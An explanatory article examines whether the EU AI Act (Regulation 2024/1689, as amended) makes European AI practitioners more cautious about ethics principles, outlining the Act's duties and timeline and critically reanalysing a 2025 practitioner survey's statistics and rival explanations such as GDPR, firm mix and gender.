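# Does the EU AI Act make European AI practitioners more cautious about implementing ethics principles?

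## What does the EU AI Act ask of developers, and since when?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. A 2025 survey of AI development teams found European respondents less familiar than North Americans with most AI ethics principles, and suggested that the Act might be making Europeans more cautious about implementing them. Whether the Act could have this effect depends first on what it requires, of whom, and from what date.

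The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, notes that regulators around the world have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules. Those rules bind organisations, and no article singles out an individual data scientist or tester. If the Act changes the work of practitioners (the people who build or deploy AI systems, including managers), it therefore does so largely through their employers, who might introduce a checklist, a legal review before release, or an audit.

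### Who has to comply

Article 3 of the Act defines two main roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, for money or for free. A deployer uses a system professionally. If a software house in Lyon sells a program that ranks job applicants and a bank in Milan shortlists candidates with it, the software house is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank whose own engineers wrote the program would be both. Providers have most of the engineering duties. Deployers of sensitive systems mainly have to follow the instructions, have a competent person oversee the output and watch for problems. Under Article 25, the bank in Milan would take on the provider's duties if it substantially modified the program.

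The Act's geographic reach depends on where a system or its output goes. Article 2 covers any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever its offices are. It also covers deployers located in the EU, and providers and deployers elsewhere if the output of their system is used in the EU. A Toronto company that sells hiring software to German employers therefore falls under the Act, while a Leeds company that serves only employers in Great Britain does not. A team based in Munich has few if any provider duties if its product goes only to American customers.

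It is less clear whether the AI Act applies in Northern Ireland, because some EU product law still applies there under the Windsor Framework, a post-Brexit arrangement. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Published EU Acts* records that the Assembly's scrutiny committee received notice of the Act in July 2024 and held no inquiry, but this does not settle the question.

The Act also does not yet apply in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which take part in the EU's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA). EU laws enter the EEA Agreement when a joint committee adds them, as the Norwegian Government's *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June* explains, and the committee has not yet added the AI Act. A Norwegian ministry note of 12 November 2026, which the legal tracking site Europalov reproduces in *KI-forordningen* (2026), gives no final date for Norway's own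 version. The government had aimed for late summer 2026 and now hopes to put a bill to parliament in spring 2027, according to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026). On 30 October it opened a consultation on the latest EU amendments, but this changes no existing Norwegian rule, according to Teige's *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* (2026). Norwegian firms whose systems are used in the EU must still follow the Act.

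Being European is therefore a poor proxy for being subject to the AI Act. The Act covers a practitioner in Boston with customers in Germany, but not one in Oslo, Manchester or Zurich who works only for domestic customers.

### Four levels of risk, and a separate track for models

The Act's duties depend on what a system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels.

The Act's strictest rules ban nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the ninth. That ban covers systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

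High-risk systems, the category below banned ones, carry the heaviest duties. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Annex I lists existing product laws. An AI component that keeps a product covered by these laws safe, for example in a surgical robot, is high-risk if the product already needs an outside safety assessment. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data, write technical documentation, keep logs, design for human oversight and test for accuracy and security. The provider must also assess the system against these requirements before selling it and keep monitoring it afterwards.

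The third level requires transparency for things like chatbots and deepfakes. The Act sets no specific requirements for other systems, such as spell checkers and AI in games. The European Commission says most AI systems pose limited or no risk, so a randomly chosen European developer probably works on something the Act regulates lightly.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models that other companies build products on. Their providers must document the model for regulators and for the companies that build on it, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models have further testing and security duties. The European Commission enforces these rules. It can demand access to a model and, in urgent cases, keep it off the market before formal proceedings begin, according to the ministry note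 in Europalov. Few teams provide general-purpose models, and Norway has few or no providers, according to the same note.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking a ban, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. The higher of the two figures applies, except for small and medium-sized companies, for which the lower one applies.

### When the duties start

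The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties take effect later, in stages. The Omnibus changed the date of the most important stage.

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; the duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers; most of the penalty rules |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; the Commission's power to fine general-purpose model providers |
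| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban; machine-readable marking by content generators that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the products covered by Annex I |

Some duties took effect before the penalties for breaching them. Under Article 113 (amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*), the bans applied six months before the chapter on penalties. The duties of general-purpose model providers applied a year before Article 101, which covers fines for those providers.

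The high-risk duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them when it took effect on 27 July. The European Union explained in the preamble that the technical standards meant to show providers how to comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise them, and that these delays had created "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". A company that wanted to prepare early was therefore working towards a deadline that moved, without the standards it needed to judge whether it had done enough.

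The postponement comes with an exemption for older systems. If a provider has lawfully put even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The exemption gives a company with a nearly finished hiring tool a reason to be less cautious and launch before December 2027.

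The Omnibus also softened the literacy duty. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must "take measures to support the development" of it, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 4 is the only part of the Act that directly concerns what practitioners know. Any effect it has had since February 2025 has probably been to raise awareness of AI's risks, but it doesn't explicitly require anyone to teach ethics principles.

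Most of the remaining amendments ease the rules for companies. Those somewhat too large to count as small or medium-sized get simplified paperwork and the lower ceiling on fines. Fewer components count as safety components, and AI in machinery moves under the machinery rules. But the Commission's AI Office becomes the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and gains powers to inspect premises and impose fines.

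Throughout 2025, the Act required a European team building an ordinary business application only to respect the bans and attend to AI literacy. Even in December 2026, the high-risk duties do not yet apply to the provider of a CV-sorting program. If the Act made such teams more cautious, it was mostly because of duties they expected or wrongly believed already applied.

### From ethics principles to legal duties

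Ethics principles are general aims for AI systems. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published a list of seven, which the Act's preamble repeats: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. The principles don't specify who must act, what they must do, by when, or what happens if they fail to. The Act adds these details for some principles but not for others.

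Transparency as a principle can mean almost anything from publishing source code to explaining a single decision to the person affected, but Article 50 requires a few specific acts. A provider must design a chatbot so that people know they are dealing with a machine, and must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a way that software can detect. A deployer that publishes a deepfake must disclose it. Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A team can meet all these duties with a model whose decisions nobody in the company can explain. Another article requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret their output, but that duty does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

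Article 10 makes non-discrimination a legal duty for providers of high-risk systems. They must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The article sets no numerical test of fairness, so engineers still have to decide which groups to compare and how large a gap is too large. Checking for bias can also require sensitive personal data, which data protection law restricts. Because the article covers only high-risk systems, it requires the makers of a hiring tool, but not those of a music recommender, to check for bias.

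Under Article 95, the AI Office and the member states encourage voluntary codes of conduct. Companies can use such a code to apply the high-risk requirements to systems that are not high-risk. They can also use it to commit to aims for which the Act sets few or no binding duties, such as limiting a system's environmental impact or designing it with a diverse team. Measures for environmental well-being are almost all voluntary. The main exception is that providers of general-purpose models must document the model's energy consumption.

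The same principle can therefore be a legal duty for one European team, a future duty for another and optional for a third. If the law itself changes practitioners' behaviour, the change should be largest where a duty applies now or will soon, and small for environmental impact or low-risk products. A general European reluctance across every principle would fit that explanation less well, although confusion about what the Act covers could cause it.

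### Three meanings of "cautious"

Suppose the Lyon software house plans to audit its hiring program for bias against women. The claim that the Act has made the company more cautious could mean at least three things.

Caution can mean delaying or skipping an ethics measure. For example, a company's lawyers might advise waiting for the official standard, and the company might then release its program without an audit.

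Caution can also mean taking more care. The engineers run the audit, but they also test for age and ethnicity, bring in an outside reviewer and write everything up, so it takes three months instead of one.

The third is withholding a product, a feature or a public claim. For example, the company finishes the audit but then deletes "tested for fairness" from its website because a regulator might ask for proof, or it switches off automatic ranking for EU customers.

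A manager at any of these companies could truthfully say in a survey that the Act had made the team more cautious. But applicants are worse protected in the first case, better protected in the second, and could be either in the third. Outsiders would also struggle to tell the companies apart, because after two months neither the delaying team nor the careful one has an audit to show.

Evidence of one kind of caution is not evidence of another. A feature's late release in Europe shows withholding, but not whether the engineers skipped their bias tests. Companies may make fewer public claims about fairness while doing more testing internally. The survey suggests caution about *implementing ethics principles*, which most naturally means delay. That is also the kind of caution that would make the Act work against its own aims.

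## Where does the claim come from, and what did the survey measure?

The suggestion that the Act makes Europeans more cautious comes from one sentence in *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, a paper from the University of Maine (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer, 2025). Baldwin and colleagues asked people who work on AI how familiar they were with nine ethics principles. On average, Europeans gave themselves the lowest ratings on eight of the nine and matched North Americans on the ninth, privacy. Baldwin and colleagues suggest this might be because "they are more cautious about implementing these principles per the ...", but they give no argument or citation for this explanation.

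That version of the paper appeared in August 2025. A revision followed in December under a new title, *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (2025), with the note "Under Review". The revision keeps the conjecture about caution and adds regression analyses, one of which is relevant to that conjecture.

### Who answered

The survey ran in August and September 2024, in the first weeks after the Act entered into force. Of the 414 respondents, 276 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They had to be fluent in English, know common programming languages, use AI tools at least weekly and have more than two years' work experience in a software-related industry. The other 138 followed links on Reddit, Quora, Kaggle, Hugging Face and the researchers' own LinkedIn and X profiles, and could enter a raffle for a $25 gift card.

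The paper says that forum participants needed two years of experience in AI development or research. But Ghanavati's invitation on the Hugging Face forum, *Study with AI researchers and development team members*, asked only for two years in software development "or a related field". So some forum respondents may have known less about AI than the paper implies. About 40% of the whole sample had two years or less of experience developing AI.

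Nearly half the respondents were developers, software architects or data scientists. Another 18% were managers and 13% were requirements analysts or product managers, who work out what a system has to do. The rest included testers, security staff, researchers and five ethicists or lawyers. Baldwin and colleagues analysed the 307 respondents with professional experience of developing AI separately from the 107 without it.

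Respondents came from 43 countries. Of the 411 who gave a location, 201 were in North America, 118 in Europe and 92 elsewhere, mostly in Africa and in Central and South America. The European group combines the EU with the UK and the EEA countries, although the Act does not bind them all equally. It also includes 12 people from other European countries. The paper's demographics table gives a European share of 25.8%, which fits 106 people and so excludes those 12. It is unclear whether the regional analyses count them as European.

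The survey used a convenience sample, as most surveys of practitioners do. It can show that the 118 Europeans who responded differed from the 201 North Americans, but extending that difference to the two workforces means assuming the respondents were representative, which this kind of sampling doesn't ensure.

### Familiarity is not caution

The nine principles come from a list that Wörsdörfer had drawn up in earlier work:

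- privacy and data protection
- respect for human rights
- democracy and the rule of law
- preventing harm and doing good
- non-discrimination
- fairness and justice
- accountability
- transparency, including whether people can get an explanation of what a system does
- responsibility towards society and the environment

Respondents rated their familiarity with each principle on a scale that ran up to "extremely familiar". Most knew the principles at least a little. Among those with AI development experience, 92.3% were at least somewhat familiar with the best-known principle, privacy, and 75.7% with the least known, democracy and the rule of law. So the regional gap is mostly in how well people knew the principles rather than whether they had heard of them.

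A familiarity rating is a person's own estimate of what they know. Baldwin and colleagues report no questions about whether respondents had delayed an ethics measure, taken more care over one or withheld a product, or about whether the Act had affected how they apply the principles. The conjecture explains the ratings only if the Act makes Europeans cautious about applying the principles, this caution leads them to work with the principles less, and the lack of practice leaves them less familiar with them. The ratings cover only familiarity, not the caution or lack of practice that would have to precede it.

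Caution also may not lower familiarity. An engineer who knows the principle of fairness and its legal risks very well might, for that reason, hold back from claiming that a hiring program is fair.

One of the more relevant questions asked whether governance initiatives, a category that covers voluntary frameworks as well as laws, had a negative impact on the respondent's work. 48% said no, 25% said yes and 15% were unsure. About half of those who said yes worried mainly that regulation would limit innovation. One respondent wrote that Europe already had such rules, sometimes made by people outside the industry, and that this had hurt the European tech market. This complaint is about business, and a company can find a law expensive and still carry out its ethics measures in full. When asked about the future of technology in their field, 66.5% expected regulation to have at least a somewhat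 positive effect. Baldwin and colleagues don't break down the answers to either question by region.

Respondents without AI development experience also explained what limited their companies' involvement with AI. Their answers are closer to evidence of withholding. Of 106 explanations, 31 concerned security and privacy and only five concerned regulation. There are no regional figures for these answers either.

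In the question closest to implementation, experienced respondents reported how often they considered ethics principles in their work. Of these, 68% said always or often, and 12% said rarely or never. The August version gives differences by role, education and gender for this question, but not by region. A regional comparison would have tested the conjecture much more directly than the familiarity ratings do, although it would still depend on people describing their own conduct honestly. One researcher admitted to putting variations of the same two reassuring sentences into every ethics statement.

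The pattern across principles also fits the conjecture poorly. If the Act were responsible, Europeans should lag mainly on the principles it turns into duties. But they lagged on eight of the nine, including environmental responsibility, which the Act leaves almost entirely to voluntary measures. The exception was privacy, the principle with the most law behind it, where Europeans did best. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, had governed it for six years by then. The conjecture could still explain this result if a law unsettles people only while it is new.

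### How strong is the regional difference?

Baldwin and colleagues used the Kruskal-Wallis test to check whether familiarity varied with location. The test ranks all respondents together by score, then compares the ranks between regions. It produces a p-value, the probability of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if location made no difference. They ran it on each respondent's average familiarity with the nine principles, and again on average familiarity with governance initiatives such as the AI Act and the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency.

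| p-value for location | With AI development experience | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with ethics principles | 0.0102 | 0.0523 |
| Familiarity with governance initiatives | 0.0003 | 0.1770 |

The conjecture rests on a p-value of 0.0102, which would be statistically significant by the usual threshold of 0.05. But that threshold allows a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test. Across 16 independent tests with no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%.

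The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. For 16 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05 / 16 = 0.0031, which keeps the risk of any false alarm across the set at 5% or less. The p-value for location is more than three times this threshold, so it does not pass.

Sixteen may be too low a count of the tests. The August version has 16 hypotheses, but the researchers tested ten of them twice, once for people with AI development experience and once for people without. That makes 26 tests and lowers the threshold to about 0.0019.

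The p-value of 0.01 is still some evidence that familiarity varies with location, even though it misses the corrected threshold. The correction is strict and misses some real differences, as Baldwin and colleagues acknowledge, so they discuss their results against both thresholds. The evidence is stronger for a difference between men and women, where the p-value of 0.0003 is well below the corrected threshold. Women reported more familiarity with every principle.

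Even a much smaller p-value for location would not show that Europe differed from all the other regions, because the test compares every region at once. Suppose the average ratings were 4.0 in North America, 3.6 in Europe and 3.6 elsewhere. The test could be significant, but only because North Americans rated themselves highly, which a European law is unlikely to explain. If the averages were instead 4.0 in North America, 3.6 in Europe and 4.0 elsewhere, Europe would differ from the rest. The conjecture requires something like this second pattern, but a small p-value could result from either.

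Finding out would require comparing the regions two at a time and correcting again for the number of comparisons. Baldwin and colleagues report no such comparisons for familiarity. They show the regional averages in a chart but don't give the numbers, so they provide no estimate of the European gap with a margin of error. Their August summary says that North Americans were more familiar with the principles than people in Europe and in other regions, so the gap seems to reflect, at least partly, high familiarity in North America.

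The evidence for a regional difference in familiarity with governance initiatives is stronger, since the p-value of 0.0003 is well below the corrected threshold. North Americans knew every initiative better than respondents from other regions did, except the AI Act, which Europeans knew best. Some of the other initiatives are American, so the difference may mostly reflect people's familiarity with their own region's rules.

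### What Europeans said they do

The answers about practice give little support to the idea that Europeans hold back. Europeans with AI development experience reported considering two principles in their work more than North Americans or anyone else did: privacy, and democracy and the rule of law. Yet Europeans also rated themselves the least familiar with democracy and the rule of law, which suggests that low familiarity with a principle is not a sign of reluctance to implement it.

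Baldwin and colleagues found a strong statistical association between a person's average familiarity with the principles and their use of them in development. But an association between individuals doesn't have to hold between regions, and for democracy and the rule of law it evidently didn't, so it doesn't justify reading the European ratings as a sign of weaker practice.

When managers were asked what their companies do to promote AI ethics, Europeans were the most likely to report ethics guidelines (63.64%), and North Americans were the most likely to report an ethics committee (57.14%). Guidelines are a modest kind of implementation, but European companies' use of them is hard to reconcile with a general retreat from ethics principles.

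However, that European figure fits seven managers out of eleven. If one of those seven had answered differently, the European share would have dropped to 55%, below the 60% share among all managers. The finding is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

Audits would be more informative, since a nervous company might put them off. Outside Europe and North America, 86.7% of managers reported regular ethics audits, which is consistent with 13 of 15. If so, the totals imply a share of about 40% for Europe and North America together, but the paper does not compare the two.

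Other regional percentages also rest on very few people. The paper prints them to two decimal places without the size of each group, but it is possible to work backwards to the smallest numbers that fit:

| Answer | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts who prioritise privacy | 88.89% (8 of 9) | 66.67% (10 of 15) |
| Analysts who prioritise transparency | 55.56% (5 of 9) | 53.33% (8 of 15) |
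| Researchers who look to academic literature for ethics guidance | 40% (2 of 5) | 77.78% (7 of 9) |
| Researchers who look to ethics workshops and conferences | 20% (1 of 5) | 55.56% (5 of 9) |

Even if analysts in both regions were equally likely to choose privacy, groups of nine and fifteen would produce a European lead at least as large as the one observed, 88.89% to 66.67%, about one time in four. The researchers' answers might suggest that Europeans engage less with ethics, but only five of the researchers were European, and three of those five relied on guidelines from their institutions.

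Baldwin and colleagues suggest that analysts in Europe and North America may prioritise privacy and transparency because existing laws stress these principles, naming the GDPR, California's privacy law and the AI Act. The August version therefore describes the Act as making Europeans more cautious about ethics principles in one passage, and as helping to make principles a higher priority in another. Both could be true of different principles or different people, but the survey didn't test either claim.

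Developers were a larger group, with about 38 Europeans and 72 North Americans. When asked how they reduce bias, Europeans leaned towards user feedback (55.26%) and identifying vulnerable groups, while North Americans leaned towards data cleaning (47.22%) and regular bias audits (43.06%). These answers suggest a difference in method more than in effort. The audit figure could be cited in support of the conjecture, but asking users what went wrong and changing the system is also a way of implementing fairness, and it takes at least as much work.

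One comment also ties an ethics measure directly to European law. When asked whether the company assesses ethical risks, a tester replied that it had to comply with EU laws and check that its app did not suggest the wrong products. If this shows caution, it is caution in the sense of taking more care.

### Does knowing the Act go with knowing the principles?

The December revision asks which of a respondent's many characteristics predict their familiarity with the principles. Ordinary regression would give each characteristic a coefficient, and choose the coefficients that bring the predictions as close as possible to the real scores. This stops working well when there are nearly as many characteristics as people, because the model can then fit the quirks of the sample. For respondents with AI development experience, Baldwin and colleagues had 141 or 142 predictors and between 141 and 178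 people. (Each option in a multiple-choice question counts as a separate predictor, which is how the number grew so large.)

They therefore used LASSO, short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". LASSO looks for the coefficients, written β, that make this total as small as possible:

squared prediction errors + λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₚ|)

The second part is a penalty on the size of the coefficients, and the number λ sets its strength. A predictor gets a nonzero coefficient only if it improves the predictions by more than it adds to the penalty. LASSO sets all other coefficients to exactly zero, so it in effect selects a short list of useful predictors.

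Familiarity with the AI Act was the strongest predictor of familiarity with the principles. Respondents who were one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) more familiar with the Act scored 0.154 scale points higher on familiarity with the principles, with the other predictors held constant. The standard error was 0.074, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.30. The link is small and only just distinguishable from zero. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because LASSO selected this predictor from more than 140 candidates using the same sample, and an ordinary standard error does not account for that selection.

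This seems to count against the conjecture but doesn't refute it. If contact with the Act put people off ethics principles, those who knew the Act best should have known the principles less well, but they knew them better. That pattern could have other explanations. People who follow AI policy hear about both the Act and the principles, and people who rate themselves highly on one familiarity question tend to do so on the next. People can also know the Act without being subject to it.

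Location was among the predictors, and LASSO did not select it, but location may still make a difference.

The LASSO penalty removes weak predictors even when their effects are real, and with fewer than 180 people a modest effect can easily look weak. LASSO also tends to keep one of several overlapping predictors and drop the others. European respondents knew the Act better than the others did, so familiarity with the Act partly indicates where a person lives.

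Some of the other predictors may also be steps through which a law affects practitioners. The model includes the methods respondents use to reduce risks, how often they consider ethics and what they think of regulation. Suppose the Act led European companies to run fewer bias audits, and their engineers learned less about fairness as a result. Location would then add little to a model that already included the audits, even though the European law had caused the change. The fact that location was not selected shows only that it added too little to the predictions once the other predictors were included.

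### Mistakes in the reporting

Some of the statistics are wrong or misread, mostly in the parts added in the revision. Baldwin and colleagues restate the coefficient of 0.154 as "15.39%", but the coefficient is in scale points, not a percentage. For someone with an average rating of 3, a 15.39% rise would be 0.46 points, three times the effect they found.

They also misread the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score for comparing statistical models. A lower AIC is better, but the revision treats falling values as a sign of worse fit.

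Some of its likelihood-ratio statistics are negative, which should be impossible. This statistic is twice the difference in ln L between a larger model and a smaller one that it contains. The larger model can always fit at least as well, because setting its extra coefficients to zero gives the smaller model. One possible cause of the negative values is that the two models covered different respondents, because people had skipped different questions. Whatever the cause, these comparisons are not a safe basis for conclusions about which factors matter.

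The description of the LASSO analysis also has a gap. An appendix lists the kinds of predictors used in the models, including age, company size, location and views on regulation. The list omits familiarity with any governance initiative, including the Act, even though familiarity with the Act was the strongest predictor.

The August version also contains errors. It says that, before the Bonferroni correction, location was related to familiarity with governance initiatives among people without AI development experience, but the p-values show that the related factor was company size (0.0179), not location (0.1770). It also reports that 43.06% of European developers identify vulnerable groups to reduce bias, but no whole number of people out of 38 gives that percentage. It matches 31 of 72, and the same percentage appears for North American developers who run bias audits, so someone probably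 copied it by mistake.

The number of participants doesn't add up either. Baldwin and colleagues recruited 450 people on Prolific, and 120 did not finish, which leaves 330. The other removals they list, such as answers that seemed to come from an AI system or took less than three minutes, account for at most 21 people from Prolific. That leaves at least 309, but the final number is 276. The gap of at least 33 may have a simple explanation, but the August version does not give one.

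None of these mistakes changes the p-value of 0.0102, and readers can check most of them. Baldwin and colleagues published all the responses and their analysis code with the revision, so anyone can now compare Europe with North America directly, leave out the 12 respondents from other European countries, or see whether Europeans consider ethics principles less often in their work. The revision lists the influence of different regulatory environments on ethical decisions as a subject for future research.

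## Could something other than the Act explain the European difference?

Even if European practitioners do know most ethics principles a little less well than North Americans, the AI Act is only one difference between the two groups. Europeans have also been subject to the GDPR since 2018, many answered the survey in a second language, and they may work in different kinds of firms. Any of these could have lowered their ratings.

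### No duty applied yet

Baldwin and colleagues collected their survey responses within two months of the Act's entry into force. No requirement applied yet, according to the timeline on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the first rules started about four months after the survey closed. If the Act influenced the responses, it did so because respondents or their employers expected it to matter later.

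Companies had plenty of time to form expectations about the Act. The Commission proposed it in 2021, and the EU's institutions reached an informal deal on the text on 9 December 2023, according to European Sources Online. A company could have started preparing then, eight months before the survey, with a fairly good idea of the final rules.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 empirical studies of practitioners, found that the prospect of regulation often changes what companies do, even before anyone enforces it. The changes it describes are new internal policies, dedicated roles and more resources for governance, which should make staff more familiar with ethics principles. Anticipating regulation could still have had the opposite effect on some teams, but the review gives little reason to expect that.

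People also have to know about a law to anticipate it. Among respondents with AI development experience, between 58% and 62% were at least somewhat familiar with each governance initiative in the survey, so about two in five were not. Europeans knew the Act better than others did, but the paper doesn't report the size of the gap. The Act could still influence engineers who have never heard of it if their company's legal department is worried about it.

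If Europeans had been dreading the Act, they might have viewed regulation in general more negatively. Baldwin and colleagues used LASSO, a method for selecting useful predictors, to find what predicts whether people view regulation's impact positively or negatively. It selected two of 150 candidates: how often people consider ethics in development, and how well they know the principle of environmental and social responsibility. It did not select location, which is evidence against widespread dread among Europeans. That evidence is weak because the analysis covered only 137 people and explained about a tenth of the variation in their views.

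A bigger problem is that the answers all come from a single period, so they can't show whether the gap opened in 2024 or years earlier. Europeans might have given the same ratings in 2020, before the Commission had proposed the Act, in which case the Act could not have caused the gap.

### Who counts as European?

The European group includes respondents from the EU, other EEA countries, the UK and possibly elsewhere. The UK had left the EU before the Commission proposed the Act. Norway didn't put its draft AI law out for consultation until 30 June 2025, according to the law firm BAHR's *Asset Management*, nine months after the survey closed.

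Mixing EU and non-EU respondents could hide a real effect of the Act. Suppose the Act had lowered familiarity by 0.3 points among EU respondents, and a third of the European group lived outside the EU and were unaffected. The group's average would fall by only 0.2 points. But mixing could also make the Act look responsible for a gap it didn't cause, for example if the low ratings came from British respondents. The paper doesn't say how many of the Europeans were British, so readers can't tell which is more likely.

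The North American group isn't free of the Act's influence either, since the Act also binds companies outside the EU that sell to EU customers. Nearly a third of all respondents worked for multinationals, but Baldwin and colleagues list no predictor for where a company sells its products. If the Act affected some North American respondents too, a comparison between regions would understate its effect.

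### Six years of the GDPR

If European law did shape the answers, the GDPR had had far more time to do so than the Act.

The GDPR probably explains why privacy was the one area where European practitioners did not lag. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners in Germany, the Netherlands, Finland and several other European countries often traced their awareness of responsible AI to the GDPR, particularly on privacy and security.

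The GDPR might also explain the lag on the other eight principles, but this is less clear. It may have led companies to focus on data protection, so that Europeans learned that subject well and had less reason to learn about the others. The survey provides weak evidence that specialising in this way has such an effect. Of all the roles, security and privacy experts were the least familiar with most principles, though not with privacy or the prevention of harm. Their job seems enough to explain this pattern, which is close to the European one. However, only 13 of the respondents with AI development experience were security and privacy experts.

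Deng and colleagues found consistently higher awareness of responsible AI in studies of European practitioners, which is evidence against the idea that the law narrowed what people know. But the finding rests mostly on separate studies of different countries, and people who agree to an interview about responsible AI probably care about it already. Baldwin and colleagues left ethics out of their consent form to avoid attracting such people.

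The survey can't separate the Act's effect from the GDPR's within the EU, where both apply. British respondents could help distinguish them, because the UK kept the GDPR in its domestic law after Brexit but has no equivalent of the Act.

### A different mix of firms

People in firms with one to five employees or more than 100 were the least familiar with all nine principles. Baldwin and colleagues suggest that large companies leave ethics to policy teams and that tiny ones lack the resources. Their explanation for tiny companies fits Deng and colleagues' finding that the pressure to survive leaves startups little room for work on responsible AI.

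If firm size affects familiarity, a regional gap can appear without any regional cause. In an invented example, familiarity averages 4.1 in mid-sized firms and 3.7 in all others, in both Europe and America. If half of the American sample but only a quarter of the European sample works in mid-sized firms, the American average is 3.9 and the European average is 3.8.

| | In mid-sized firms (average 4.1) | In other firms (average 3.7) | Overall average |
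|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 50% | 50% | 3.9 |
| Europe | 25% | 75% | 3.8 |

Europeans score 0.1 points lower on average, although a European and an American in the same kind of firm know the principles equally well. This false gap is the difference in the shares multiplied by the difference in familiarity, or 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1.

By the same formula, the shares would have to differ by 50 percentage points to produce a gap of 0.2 points, which is a lot. The survey also has only weak evidence that size matters for familiarity with the principles (p = 0.14), but strong evidence that it matters for familiarity with governance initiatives (p < 0.0001). A different mix of firms therefore more plausibly explains the regional difference in knowledge of laws and frameworks than the one in knowledge of principles.

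The type of company could matter in the same way. Government and academic respondents knew the principles best, while those in startups and multinationals knew them least. The p-value for company type was 0.046, which is not significant after correcting for multiple tests. The paper doesn't report company size or type by region, so it is unclear whether either differed between regions.

Banks and hospitals have long had their own rules on discrimination and safety, so their engineers may know some principles from older law. Sector is harder to examine, though, because it is not among the listed predictors. The closest substitute is a question about what respondents with AI development experience use AI for in their products. They could choose more than one answer, and 97 chose financial services, 81 healthcare and 71 human resources.

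### A different mix of people

Gender is the best-supported explanation among the personal characteristics, because the gap between men and women was the only difference in familiarity with the principles that remained significant after the correction. Women made up 31% of the sample, but the paper doesn't report their share in each region. If women rated themselves 0.4 points higher than men, and made up 40% of the North Americans but 25% of the Europeans, the North American average would be 0.06 points higher. That difference is small, but it could add to one caused by the mix of firms.

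The regional percentages let us estimate how the mix of roles differed. Those for managers best fit 11 Europeans and 35 North Americans. Combined with the figures for developers, analysts and researchers, they imply that managers made up about 17% of the Europeans in these four roles and 27% of the North Americans. Managers were the most familiar with all the principles, so having a smaller share of them put the European sample at a disadvantage in familiarity.

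The difference in the number of managers was slight, though. Even if managers rated themselves half a point higher than everyone else, it would create a gap of less than 0.05 points. In the December revision, differences between roles account for an estimated 2.9% of the variation in familiarity with the principles and 15.5% of the variation in how often people consider ethics in their work. Role would therefore be a more serious rival explanation if a regional gap appeared in the second measure.

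How people found the survey may matter more. Prolific supplied respondents from an EU pool, a US pool and a "world pool", but some others came through the researchers' LinkedIn and X accounts, whose followers are mainly computer science researchers and developers. The researchers study privacy and AI ethics at an American university, so their followers are probably more often American than the average developer, and may know more about AI ethics. A few such respondents wouldn't change the results much, but the paper doesn't report how many there were, or how many respondents in each region came from Prolific. The bias could also run the other way, since at least one forum invitation required little experience with AI.

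Prolific's pay may also have attracted people of different seniority in the two regions, because an average of $12.58 an hour is worth more to a developer in Lisbon than to one in Seattle.

Language is another possible explanation. Prolific respondents had to be fluent in English, and the researchers removed nine forum responses with written answers in other languages, but fluent speakers can still hesitate over terms like "beneficence" and "freedom of privileges", which the survey used in its names for the principles. Familiar wording could explain why privacy was an exception, because the survey called it "data protection and the right to privacy", and "data protection" is the standard term in European law. Language explains the result for democracy and the rule of law less well, because those terms are also common in EU vocabulary, yet Europeans rated that principle lower than other respondents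 did. People in different countries may also use rating scales differently, even when they answer in their first language.

### Why more controls would not be enough

The usual remedy for differences like these is regression with control variables, which compares Europeans with North Americans who are similar in other respects. A simple version would be:

familiarity = a + b × Europe + c × firm size + d × gender + error

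Here "Europe" is 1 for a European and 0 for a North American, so b is the gap between Europeans and North Americans of the same gender in firms of the same size. In the invented example above, b would be zero.

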